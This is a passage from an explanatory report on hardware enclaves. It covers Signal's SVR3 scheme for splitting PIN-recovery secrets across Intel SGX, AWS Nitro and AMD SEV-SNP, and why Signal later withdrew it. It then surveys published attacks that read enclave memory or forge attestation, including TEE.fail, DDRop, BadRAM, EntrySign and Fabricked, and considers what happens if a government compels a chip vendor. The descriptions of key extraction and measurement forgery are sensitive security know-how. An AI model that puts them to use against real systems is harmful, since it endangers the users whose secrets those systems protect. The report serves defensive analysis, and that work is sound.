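Protecting the log does not protect the counters, which are in a separate database. An attacker might leave the log untouched and restore only an old copy of the memory page that holds one user's counter. SVR3 detects this with a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of many items into a single root hash. The tree covers every user's record, the latest final log entry and the number of log entries the server has applied. Before using a record, the enclave copies it onto one page of memory with the log entry and that number, and checks all three against the same root. To restore an old record undetected, the attacker would also have to restore the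 old root and the log, and Raft's new defences protect the log.

This argument assumes that an attacker can restore only whole pages of memory, but SGX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and someone on the memory bus can replay single blocks. The authors proposed closing this gap by rerunning the critical steps whenever they are interrupted, which they estimated would add at most 36.6 milliseconds. The implementation they tested did not include this fix, and they had no way to apply it on Nitro.

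None of these measures helps against an attack that reads the enclave's memory. If such an attack succeeds, that cloud no longer protects the user's secret, and the user depends on the other two.

### Upgrades through the client

A service that keeps its data only in memory cannot restart its machines for a security update. Signal instead adds servers with the new firmware one at a time and then shuts down the old ones. A new server gets the data only if its attestation shows that it runs exactly the same code as the existing ones.

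This rule also stops an administrator from copying the data to a modified program, but it blocks legitimate upgrades too. The data therefore moves through users' phones. Each version of the app contains a list of the enclave code it accepts. When an update adds a new enclave version to the list, the phone takes the secret from its own storage, or recovers it from the old servers, and backs it up to the new ones. An app update takes about 90 days to reach all users, so Signal has to run the old and new services together for that long.

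Users must still trust the app, since a malicious version could accept malicious enclaves or send the PIN to someone. Signal publishes the app's code so that others can inspect it. It also publishes the enclaves' code, but the three types are not equally easy to check. According to Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service v2/3*, anyone can rebuild the SGX and Nitro versions from source and get the same measurement. The AMD version is a whole virtual machine, and rebuilding it does not produce an identical image each time. Signal therefore publishes the finished image, and anyone who wants to check it has to inspect its contents.

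All three clouds run essentially the same program, about 8,800 lines of C++. A bug in that program could lead to a common-cause failure, which using different chips would not prevent. A malicious Signal administrator would be well placed to exploit such a bug because they would control the host machines in all three clouds.

Signal has had bugs of this kind in its contact discovery service, which runs in SGX. In August 2026, CyberInsider reported that researchers at the security firm V12 had found two. A malicious server operator could use them to read the enclave's memory, and could use one of them to run code inside the enclave. V12 extracted the enclave's private key on real SGX hardware without exploiting any flaw in Intel's chip. Signal has since fixed both bugs. Splitting secrets across enclaves would not have protected SVR3 from a similar bug in its own program if an attacker could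 exploit it on all three platforms.

### Speed and cost

Connell and colleagues measured SVR3 on Signal's staging system, a test version of the service sized for 10 million users. It had five servers per cloud and tolerated one rollback. For the end-to-end test, they spread each cloud's servers over several regions, and a client contacted the three clouds one after another. Storing a key took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering it took almost exactly as long. Waiting for the servers to respond took about 253 milliseconds (69.3%), and attestation took about 109 (29.9%).

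Most of the delay came from the network. A single SGX server that didn't have to contact other servers answered in 1.47 milliseconds. Users recover a key only when they lose or replace a phone, so a wait of a third of a second is hardly a burden.

The authors also tested each enclave type separately, with three servers per cluster and no protection against rollback:

| Enclave type | Recoveries per second | Average time at 100 client threads | What attestation covers |
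|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX (Azure) | about 1,000 | 98.3 ms | one program library |
| AWS Nitro | about 1,700 | 56.9 ms | a container image |
| AMD SEV-SNP (Google Cloud) | about 3,300 | 32.3 ms | a whole virtual machine |

The AMD cluster was the fastest, but its attestation covered the most software, and someone has to audit all of it. Recovery needs all three clouds, so the slowest limits the whole service. However, Signal planned for only one request per second per million users, or 500 per second for 500 million.

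The staging system cost $2,110 a month, or $0.0025 per user per year. The authors estimated that a full-size system for 500 million users, with seven larger servers per cloud, would cost $37,663 a month at list prices, or $0.0009 per user per year. The SGX part accounts for about $14,200 of that monthly total, so adding the other two vendors would cost roughly $280,000 a year. These figures cover servers and network traffic but not the engineers who maintain the three platforms.

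### Deployment and withdrawal

Connell and colleagues called SVR3 the first deployed key-recovery system to split trust across different enclave types and clouds. They wrote that part of it, the modified Raft protocol, had reached millions of users through SVR2, which used it on SGX alone. The full system, with secrets divided among three clouds, was still "in the process of deployment" when the paper appeared in July 2024.

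In the notes for version 0.36.0 of libsignal, the code library that Signal's apps share, Signal's *Releases* described the SVR3 work as experimental and not yet for use. According to Signal, version 0.45.0 moved the AMD part from Azure to Google Cloud so that Microsoft no longer hosted two of the three shares. On 28 May 2024, the code change *SVR3* added support for production enclaves on all three platforms (moiseev-signal, 2024).

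Less than ten months later, Signal removed SVR3 from libsignal. The release notes for version 0.67.4 include the line "Completely remove SVR3 support", with no reason given. The messaging company Beeper, which maintains its own copy of libsignal, reproduced the notes in its *Releases* on 12 March 2025. Because the notes describe only the library and not how the apps used it, they don't establish whether any ordinary user's secret was ever divided among the three clouds.

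SVR2 remained in service. Beeper's copy of the release notes lists new production enclaves for it in version 0.71.0, in May 2025, and Signal added more that July. According to Signal's repository, "SVR2 only supports SGX", so PIN-based recovery again depends on one vendor.

Green's scenario from 2020 therefore still applies. WireTap has since extracted an attestation key from the generation of Intel processors that Signal rented for the SGX part of SVR3. With such a key and administrator access, an attacker could add a fake SVR2 server, receive the database and guess PINs without limit. In SVR3, the attacker would have obtained only one of the three OPRF keys for each user this way, and would still have had only a few guesses at each PIN.

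In July 2025, Signal added another service, SVR-B, for backups of the messages themselves. A 64-character recovery key protects these backups (Signal's *Introducing Signal Secure Backups*, jimio, 2025), so they don't depend on a short PIN. But the recovery key stays the same from one backup to the next, so someone who had collected old backups and later learned the key could read messages the user had since deleted.

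To prevent this, the phone mixes an extra secret into the encryption of each backup and stores the data it needs to recreate that secret in SVR-B's enclaves. The next backup overwrites that data, which makes the old backup unreadable even with the recovery key. An attacker who broke the enclaves could save these secrets before they disappeared, but would still need the recovery key to read anything. Breaking SVR-B is therefore less serious than breaking SVR2, where the only other obstacle may be a four-digit PIN.

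*Forward Secrecy for Signal Secure Backups* (Connell, 2026) describes SVR-B as a new deployment of Signal's existing recovery system. It doesn't name the hardware, but the existing system was SVR2, which runs on SGX alone, so SVR-B probably does too.

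## Attacks that reach several vendors at once

Splitting a secret between vendors works best if an attacker needs a different technique for each type of enclave. Since December 2024, researchers have disclosed four physical attacks that affect both Intel's and AMD's enclaves. All four exploit a compromise that both companies made when they extended memory encryption to large servers. Two of them, TEE.fail (October 2025) and DDRop (September 2026), work on the DDR5 memory in current machines.

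### How Intel and AMD encrypt memory

A processor with enclaves encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Intel and AMD both use AES-XTS, a standard method that treats each 16-byte block separately. If P is the data in a block, E is encryption with the chip's secret key and T is a value that depends on the block's address, the memory module stores

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

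The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing a 1 wherever they differ. Because of T, the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes between writes, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Someone watching the wires between the processor and memory can therefore tell when a value repeats. If they know some of the values in advance, they can compile a dictionary of the matching ciphertexts and recognise those values later.

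An attacker who can also interfere with the memory can replace current ciphertext with an older copy. The old ciphertext still decrypts without an error, so the processor can't tell that the data is out of date. Cryptographers call the missing guarantee freshness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Adding a message authentication code, a short tag that exposes altered data, would not be enough, because the attacker can restore the old tag together with the old data and the two will match.

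Intel's original SGX, on PC processors, had better protection. It mixed a changing counter into each write and used a hash tree, like the one in Signal's service, to check that the counters were current. The counters and tree require extra storage and memory traffic, and Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says server chips omit them because of memory bandwidth. According to the poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel weakened the encryption to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

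Physical attacks on the older design cost more and revealed less. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) could see which addresses an SGX processor used but could not recognise the data. The address pattern still leaked confidential data from a spell checker and a database. Chuang and colleagues report earlier estimates of about $170,000 for such equipment. They add that projects relying on enclaves often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, and cite Secret Network's technical paper as an example.

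### TEE.fail

WireTap had already shown that deterministic encryption leaks keys on servers with older DDR4 memory. For TEE.fail, the same team, mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built a DDR5 interposer from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. They tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 processor, and Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected too. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, as whoever runs the server usually does. The attack takes three minutes, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

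On the Intel machine, the researchers targeted the Provisioning Certification Key, which a special enclave on each server holds and uses to certify the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. The enclave signs with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature algorithm. For every signature, it picks a new random number k and uses it in a long calculation that repeatedly looks up entries in a table. The table's contents are public, so the researchers could build a dictionary of their ciphertexts. They matched ciphertexts on the memory bus against this dictionary to learn which entry the enclave had used at each step, and each entry revealed a few more bits of k.

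Anyone who knows k for one signature can calculate the private key. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r·d) / k

where h is the hash of the message and d is the private key. Rearranging gives d = (s·k - h) / r. In arithmetic modulo 11, suppose the private key is 7 and the enclave signs with k = 3, r = 5 and h = 4, which makes s = 2. An observer who has learned k calculates 2·3 - 4 = 2 and divides by 5. The answer is 7, because 5·7 = 35, which leaves 2. The real numbers are about 77 digits long, but the calculation is just as easy for a computer.

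Intel's verification service rated the server "UpToDate", so even a client that required the latest patches would have accepted it. The researchers used the stolen key to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report. Splitting a secret between SGX and TDX therefore gives no protection against this attack, even though they are separate products.

Chuang and colleagues then tried the forgeries on working systems. BuilderNet, an Ethereum block-building service, uses TDX so that its users don't have to trust its operators. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

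Phala's dstack, a toolkit for running ordinary applications in TDX, failed for every application that relied on it. The researchers ran two of these applications, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, without enclave protection. Both still passed attestation, including the check on NVIDIA's GPU. The researchers passed that check with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer, because nothing in the report tied it to a particular machine.

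*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chipmakers. This is fair from the customer's point of view, since the applications passed NVIDIA's check while running unprotected. But the researchers forged only Intel's half of the evidence. They borrowed NVIDIA's half and did not extract a key from its chip.

The TEE.fail attack on Secret Network extracted a node's private key directly from its enclave, without a forged attestation, and used it to obtain the network's master key. Secret Network's *Secret Labs response to TEE.fail DDR5 vulnerability* states that neither data nor funds were at risk, because the network already had measures against WireTap. Those measures only restrict who may join, so an operator already admitted could still read the key from their own server.

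AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops a malicious hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory but has no effect on someone watching the memory bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran in a SEV-SNP virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was "constant-time", meaning that neither its speed nor the addresses it uses depend on the key. Programmers rely on this technique to prevent leaks, but it doesn't help if the attacker can recognise the data itself.

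The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one because Chuang and colleagues report no theft of AMD's own attestation key. Suppose a service splits a key between Intel and AMD enclaves and sends a share to any machine that passes attestation. An attacker could use TEE.fail on a server at home to obtain the Intel share, but would have to attack the machine that holds the AMD share to get that one.

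No update can change the encryption on existing chips, but software can make repeated ciphertexts rarer by adding a counter with a random starting value to each block before encryption. The researchers suggest this in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). The counters would take up half of every block and would not stop an attacker from restoring an old block along with its counter.

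### BadRAM and Battering RAM

BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024, needs less than $10 of equipment. It makes a memory module misreport its size, so that two addresses point to the same memory location. An attacker can then use the second address to copy the ciphertext of protected memory and restore it later. Deterministic encryption does little to prevent this because the restored data decrypts normally, according to the research team's site, *Rogue Memory*.

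BadRAM affected AMD much more than Intel. Wilke, a member of the team, describes in a dissertation how the attack forged SEV-SNP attestation reports, while Intel's chips checked for duplicate addresses at startup and so blocked such attacks on SGX and TDX. According to heise's *BadRAM*, the attacker learned only the pattern of writes on Intel's enclaves, not the data. AMD then released firmware with countermeasures. A secret split between the two vendors would have survived because Intel's chips made a check that AMD's did not.

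Less than a year later, a single device called Battering RAM got past both vendors' defences. It is an interposer for DDR4 memory that costs less than $50. The Hacker News' *$50 Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel* (2025) describes how it behaves normally until the machine's startup checks are over, then begins redirecting addresses. According to Keysight, its builders could read and write SGX memory in plaintext and falsify the attestation of AMD virtual machines.

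### DDRop

DDR5 memory uses a different command format that makes this redirection impractical. DDRop instead makes the memory module discard selected writes. The processor continues as if the new data had been stored, and the next read returns the old data. De Meulemeester and colleagues, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, put the cost of parts at $159 per device, excluding development and assembly. The device takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to alter data, not just read it, on a fully updated TDX system.

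On TDX, the attack starts with page tables, which determine what physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Intel's firmware keeps these tables encrypted so that the hypervisor cannot edit them. Before using a new table, the firmware fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so data the attacker planted there earlier stays and becomes the table. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

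The researchers used this access to read a victim's memory. Debug mode lets the hypervisor inspect a virtual machine, and each machine has a record of whether the mode is on. The attackers' machine could overwrite a victim's record, but only with data encrypted under the wrong key, which turned into random bits when the processor decrypted it. Each attempt therefore had a 50% chance of switching debug mode on. The hypervisor could then copy the victim's memory through Intel's debugging interface and restore the original record, leaving no sign of the attack in the victim's attestation.

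The attackers also forged a measurement. They started their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor, and replaced its recorded measurement with that of legitimate software. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false value. A client following a normal key-release policy would have sent its secret to the attackers.

TDX has two modes for detecting altered memory. The default, logical integrity, uses one bit to mark whether each piece of memory belongs to a confidential virtual machine. The optional cryptographic integrity mode also stores an authentication code and checks it on every read, as a contributor explains in *Intel TDX Security and Side Channels*, a thread on Flashbots' forum. Cryptographic integrity blocks the attack on another customer's machine but not the forged measurement, so customers who turn on this mode are still exposed to impostors,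 because the attackers' own key protects the record they change.

TEE.fail extracts a key that the attacker can use to forge reports anywhere, long after removing the interposer. With DDRop, the key never leaves the chip, and the attacker needs a machine with the attack device installed to produce each false measurement. Intel can revoke a stolen key if it learns which one was taken, but a report made with DDRop comes from a genuine chip whose key is still sound, so there may be nothing to revoke.

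On AMD's SEV-SNP, De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines, but they report forged attestation only for TDX. The results of the four attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Cost of parts | Result on Intel | Result on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | under $10 | pattern of writes only | forged attestation |
| Battering RAM (DDR4) | under $50 | SGX memory read and altered | falsified attestation |
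| TEE.fail (DDR5) | under $1,000 | stolen key, forged SGX and TDX attestation | keys read from inside a virtual machine |
| DDRop (DDR5) | $159 | TDX memory read, forged measurement | interference with virtual machines |

The first attack damaged AMD's attestation more than Intel's, and the last two damaged Intel's more. The vendors' encryption shares a weakness, but the damage differs because they surround the encryption with different firmware and checks. Nobody could have predicted from the encryption alone which vendor would do worse, so a service can't rely on choosing the safer one in advance.

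### Out of scope

AMD's notice on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reply to Battering RAM. Both refer to a table in a technical paper that lists which threats SEV-SNP covers. Intel took the same position in its responses to WireTap and TEE.fail.

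Customers are more likely to see the marketing. Intel (2026) promises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads" in its *Platform Security Report*. When KU Leuven announced the Battering RAM attack, it noted that the industry presents these technologies as protecting data even from the cloud provider, and concluded that this promise doesn't fully hold. The security writer Bruce Schneier said of the need for physical access, "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

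Rob Stubbs, a reader, replied to Schneier that a processor can hardly protect a whole system against every physical threat, since that would take tamper-resistant casings like those of dedicated security modules. He argued that enclaves are still valuable because they protect data from malicious software on the same machine and show which code is running.

That is enough for a company that only wants protection from hackers. A company that bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider loses much of that benefit, because the provider controls the machine's hypervisor and can send a technician to open it, which is all DDRop requires.

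### Other weaknesses the vendors share

Speculative execution is another possible common cause besides memory encryption, because processors from every major vendor use it and can leak data in similar ways. The Hacker News reports that VMScape, an attack across the boundary between virtual machines and their host, affected both AMD's Zen processors and Intel's older Coffee Lake. VMScape targeted ordinary virtual machines, not enclaves. Other flaws of this kind affect only one vendor, such as *SKYFALL*, a 2026 attack on AMD.

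Programs can also leak secrets through the processor's caches, small fast memories that programs share. In April 2026, researchers described TDXRay, which lets a malicious host infer data from a TDX virtual machine by watching its cache use. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), says developers can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines when writing software that runs inside the enclave. But a service that runs the same program on Intel and AMD machines may leak the same secret on both if the program was written without such precautions.

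Confidential virtual machines from both vendors usually run Linux, so a weakness in how Linux behaves under a hostile hypervisor can affect both. In the Heckler attack, the hypervisor sends the virtual machine false interrupts, the signals that tell an operating system to stop and deal with an event. *Intel TDX Security and Side Channels* lists Heckler as a problem for both SEV-SNP and TDX. Connection protocols can also be a shared weakness. The relay attacks in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) exploit the link between attestation and encryption rather than a particular chip.

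Intel, AMD, AWS and NVIDIA all sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, though not all with the same curve. A mathematical break of ECDSA, or a large enough quantum computer, could let an attacker forge reports from all four without access to any server.

### Shared flaws and separate access

Even with a flaw in every vendor's chips, an attacker must still exploit it against enough shares to recover the secret. A break of ECDSA would work from anywhere, but an attack on memory requires someone to open particular servers. If the shares are in three companies' data centres, the attacker needs three separate intrusions. The memory attack also requires control of each host's software, so bribing a technician may not be enough.

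Suppose all three enclave types have the same memory flaw, recovery needs all three shares, and an attacker has a 5% chance of getting an interposer into each of the three clouds. If these chances are independent, the probability of succeeding in all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Because the enclaves share the flaw, all of this protection comes from keeping them in separate buildings.

Forged attestation removes much of this protection. If the service sends one of the shares to any machine with a valid report, the attacker can buy a server, forge the report at home and receive that share. The attacker then needs to breach only two clouds, and the probability of success rises to 1 in 400. If the attacker can forge reports from two vendors, it rises to 1 in 20. This is a realistic concern for Intel and AMD, since TEE.fail forges Intel's reports and Battering RAM falsifies those of AMD machines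 with DDR4 memory. A service that still accepts such machines could send both shares to someone who has never entered a data centre.

A single cause can give an attacker access to hardware at several providers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders at the data centre, tampering during delivery, and compulsion by the authorities as ways an attacker might get to the hardware. A corrupt technician normally works for one provider, but a supplier of memory modules may serve all three and could plant a device in each cloud before the machines are switched on. A government with jurisdiction over all three providers could order them to cooperate.

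An interposer also stays in the server after it is installed. DDRop needs one brief visit, after which the attacker works entirely through software, so the visits to different clouds could be months apart. Share refresh makes previously stolen shares useless, but a device still in the server can expose the new share too. To remove such an attacker, the operator has to inspect or replace the hardware before refreshing the shares.

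A service can restore some of the separation by restricting more tightly which machines may receive a share. Blockchain networks have begun to require evidence that a server is in a trusted data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which users approve individual processors they know to be in secure places. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless, because the policy would not list that server's processor. An attacker would have to reach an approved machine in each cloud. Whoever keeps the list would have to check every replacement server before adding it.

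## Failure or coercion of a vendor's root of trust

Attacking the memory bus requires someone to open a server, but exploiting a flaw in the vendor's firmware or microcode usually requires only control of the host's software, which every cloud provider has. Such a flaw also affects all chips of the same generation. These flaws are best documented in AMD's SEV-SNP, where researchers disclosed at least six between February 2025 and November 2026. Several of them let an attacker forge attestation reports as well as read memory.

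### EntrySign

Microcode is the set of low-level instructions that determines how a processor carries out ordinary instructions. AMD can correct it after a chip has been sold, and the processor accepts a correction only if AMD has signed it. According to Security Affairs, five Google researchers reported a way around this check in September 2024.

The flaw, known as EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), came from an insecure hash function, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. AMD's chips store a hash of AMD's public key, and each microcode update includes the full key. The processor hashes that key, checks that the result matches the stored value, and then uses the key to check the update's signature. AMD had computed the hash with AES-CMAC, an authentication code that is safe only while its own key stays secret. The researchers found that several generations of chips shared the same AES-CMAC key, which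 AMD had taken from an example in a public standard. They could therefore construct a different public key with the same hash and sign any microcode they liked.

An attacker with administrator rights on an unpatched host could sign microcode as if they had AMD's signing key, although nobody had stolen it. AMD warns that malicious microcode could expose or alter a confidential virtual machine's data, and lists server chips from all five generations of its Zen design as affected. It sent most of the server fixes to manufacturers in December 2024 but did not list Zen 5 as affected until April 2025.

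### Attacks through the chip's internal network

AMD's root of trust is the Platform Security Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip as the CPU cores. It starts and measures confidential virtual machines, signs their reports, and fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. Its reads and writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and a malicious hypervisor, yet both can change some of the network's settings. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces a class of attacks to this conflict. A group at ETH Zurich has published four of them.

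In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) installed a modified BIOS and found that SEV-SNP still started, because nothing verifies the BIOS. The Infinity Fabric has separate routing rules for memory and for devices. The modified BIOS could not change the memory rules, but it could change the device rules, which took precedence. The researchers used this to divert the security processor's writes while it was setting up the ownership table. Start-up finished normally, but the table no longer kept the hypervisor out. The researchers could then forge attestation reports, or switch a victim's machine to debug mode to read and change its memory.

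*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that requires control of only the hypervisor. The researchers took control registers that the hypervisor is not allowed to write to and moved them to addresses that overlapped with the memory of a virtual machine they controlled. They then asked the security processor for a routine operation on that memory. Because the security processor has the highest privileges on the chip, its write landed in the registers. The researchers used such writes to turn off the check that keeps attached devices out of confidential virtual machines. The attack takes 1 to 25 milliseconds and worked every time. AMD (2026) adds that one of the two underlying flaws could let an attacker run code on the security processor itself.

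In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) changed a setting, without altering the routing, so that the security processor bypassed the main processor's caches. These caches often hold newer data than memory does, so the security processor read out-of-date values, and the caches later overwrote some of what it had written. This let the researchers forge the record of a machine's measurement and debug setting. They report a 100% success rate with hypervisor access alone, whereas AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says the attack depends on precise timing. Both may be right, since a hypervisor controls much of the timing on its machine.

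The Mior attack, published in November 2026, diverts the start-up writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team chose a card because they believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and a card can return what it received. Their debug-mode attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious virtual machine produced valid reports that described a harmless one. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, but the server must contain a suitable device.

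### SKYFALL

The SKYFALL attack (CVE-2026-40671) reads data without changing it. To save time, AMD's processors use a short hash of an address to predict where its data is in the cache, and different addresses can have the same hash. According to *SKYFALL*, an attacker can choose an address with the same hash as the address of protected data and so sample data the processor should keep out of reach.

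The hypervisor first makes a confidential machine fail to start, which leaves part of its saved state in the cache. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key this way. They had modified the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. According to The Hacker News, they think a real attacker could reach the same moment by stepping through the machine's instructions. A secret share could be exposed the same way when an enclave loads it for use.

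| Flaw | Access needed | Result | Chips affected | Fixes for server makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign | host administrator | malicious microcode | Zen 1 to 5 | December 2024; Zen 5 planned for April 2025 |
| Fabricked | hypervisor and BIOS | memory read and altered, forged attestation | Zen 5; AMD also patched Zen 3 and 4 | November–December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | hypervisor | memory read and altered, forged attestation | Zen 4 and 5; one of its two flaws also on Zen 3 | November–December 2025 |
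| Staleus | hypervisor | memory read and altered | Zen 4 and 5 | November–December 2025 |
| Mior | hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | memory read and altered, forged attestation | Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and 4 | planned for December 2026 |
| SKYFALL | hypervisor | registers and some memory read | shown on EPYC server chips | planned for November 2026 |

AMD's component updates for Mior and SKYFALL are dated 12 August 2026, but customers have to wait for their server makers to include them in a BIOS release. Earlier fixes did not end the attacks. *RMPocalypse* (2025) attacked the ownership table on every generation that supports SEV-SNP, and Mior reached the table again after the fix for Fabricked.

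This record doesn't show that AMD's enclaves are weaker than Intel's. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's equivalent checks but found it infeasible because they are proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published code that helped them, and it has released the security processor's firmware for one Zen 4 product line. Staleus doesn't apply to Intel TDX, which has no such co-processor, but TDX has had other flaws. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical ones in TDX software.

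### Three levels of key loss

An attacker who uses one of these flaws to forge a report needs a vulnerable machine each time. A stolen key is more convenient, and which machines' reports it can forge depends on whether it belongs to one machine, a family of chips or the vendor.

A thief with one machine's attestation key can't decrypt other machines' memory, but can run a thousand impostors in different countries, all using that chip's certificate, because most clients accept any genuine chip of the right type and version. A client looking for a particular server may not be safe either. SC Media reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine. The impostors keep working until the vendor revokes the key or clients stop accepting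 that firmware version.

WireTap and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel servers. AMD's attestation keys change with the firmware version, so a stolen key becomes useless once clients require a newer version. But a thief who has the chip's underlying secret may be able to compute the new key. The security processor handles that secret, so any attack that runs code there is especially serious. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that requires physical access. AMD considers it out of scope but began releasing fixes in December 2025.

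A leaked key exposes more machines if a whole chip family shares it. On 31 March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted the SGX Global Wrapping Key from Gemini Lake, a line of Intel processors for cheap PCs. This key encrypts a secret that Intel burns into each chip's fuses, and SGX derives other keys from that secret. No update can change the fuses, so the only complete remedy is to stop trusting that family. An attacker would still need the encrypted secret from each chip they wanted to imitate. Nobody has publicly shown the same extraction on the Xeon processors that clouds use.

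Theft of the vendor's own keys would have the widest effect. A thief with the certificate-signing key could generate a key pair on a laptop and certify it as belonging to a new chip with the latest firmware. Revoking that certificate would achieve little, because the thief could issue another. A thief with the firmware-signing key could sign malicious firmware that genuine chips would accept, but would still have to get it installed. To recover, the vendor would have to replace its keys, and clients would have to reject the old ones. Any chip with the old public key for checking firmware fixed in permanent memory would still accept the thief's firmware. No theft of either key from Intel or AMD is publicly known.

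### Revocation and recovery

Clients usually respond to a flaw by raising the lowest firmware version they accept. For Zen 3 servers, AMD set the minimum at 24 (0x18 in its notation) after EntrySign. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) raised it to 29 for Fabricked. A client that still uses 24 as its minimum will accept machines vulnerable to Fabricked. A machine on older firmware can't pass just by reporting version 29, because it lacks that version's attestation key.

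This works only if the client knows which minimum number to require. AMD's notice on Staleus gives none, and on 24 September 2026 AMD removed the numbers from its notice on BreakFAST without explanation. The same packages fixed Fabricked, Staleus and BreakFAST, so Fabricked's minimum is a rough guide to all three. But attestation doesn't cover the BIOS, so if part of a fix is there, a dishonest provider could install the new security firmware, keep the old BIOS and still report the right number.

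Secrecy before disclosure causes another delay. The ETH Zurich team told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. AMD sent fixes to server makers in November and December and published its notice on 14 April 2026. For about eight months, the public had no warning that a valid report might be false. After a notice appears, providers must still install the update and restart their machines, and a service that raises its minimum accepted version before then locks out its own servers. SGX.fail found in 2022 that attestation still rated vulnerable Intel machines as trusted months after disclosure.

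A vendor that learns which chip's key has been extracted can revoke that chip's certificate, and clients will notice if they check the revocation list. Researchers report the keys they extract, but a thief can use a stolen key so rarely that nobody has reason to investigate.

An update can't undo a leak, so an owner who kept the whole secret in AMD enclaves has to replace it and, like Secret Network, can't protect data that an attacker has already copied. If the owner kept only one share there, they can refresh the shares instead of replacing the secret, once the machines are patched and the policy rejects older versions.

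### A vendor under orders

A government that can compel a vendor can defeat its enclaves without finding a flaw in them. Schlüter and colleagues note that only AMD controls the security processor's firmware, so AMD could sign a version with a backdoor for a cloud provider to install on the target's server. That firmware could copy the customer's memory while reporting the correct measurement of the customer's code. An AMD attestation report identifies the firmware by version number, not by hash, so it could look the same with or without the backdoor.

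The vendor could instead certify a key held by a program that simulates a chip on an ordinary computer. If a service releases a key or share to any machine that passes attestation, the government could obtain it without the cloud provider's help.

Customers would have little chance of noticing either altered firmware or a simulated chip. Someone with access to the server could copy the firmware from the motherboard and find that it differed from the public release with the same version number. A simulated chip might be detected if its certificate named a chip the vendor had never made, or if the same chip appeared in two places at once, but a single client sees only a valid certificate. Customers would probably find out only through an employee or a leaked document.

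No government is publicly known to have forced an enclave vendor to do either of these things. The nearest precedent is a 2016 US court order that told Apple to write and sign iPhone software removing the limits on passcode guesses. Apple refused, and the government withdrew after finding another way into the phone. The public learned of the order because prosecutors sought it openly and Apple fought it. Covert cooperation can stay hidden much longer. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and had it sell weakened cipher machines for decades, and the full story came out only in 2020. The lack of a known case among enclave vendors is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

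A transparency log would make it harder for a vendor to release firmware secretly. The vendor would enter the hash of every release in a public record that nobody could alter unnoticed, and chips or clients would refuse firmware that was not in it. Apple does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models. It logs every production build, and users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. A government could still order a backdoored release, but the vendor would have to publish its hash, and outsiders could ask what had changed. Independent observers would also need to compare copies of the log, in case the vendor showed the target a different one.

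A log entry proves only that a release exists, so someone still has to check that the release is harmless. AMD's published source code helps with this only if outsiders can confirm that the signed firmware was built from it. A simulated chip could evade the log altogether by reporting the hash of a harmless, logged release that it isn't running. Catching this would require the vendor to log its chip certificates too, and someone independent to match them to real processors.

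### What the other vendors' shares protect

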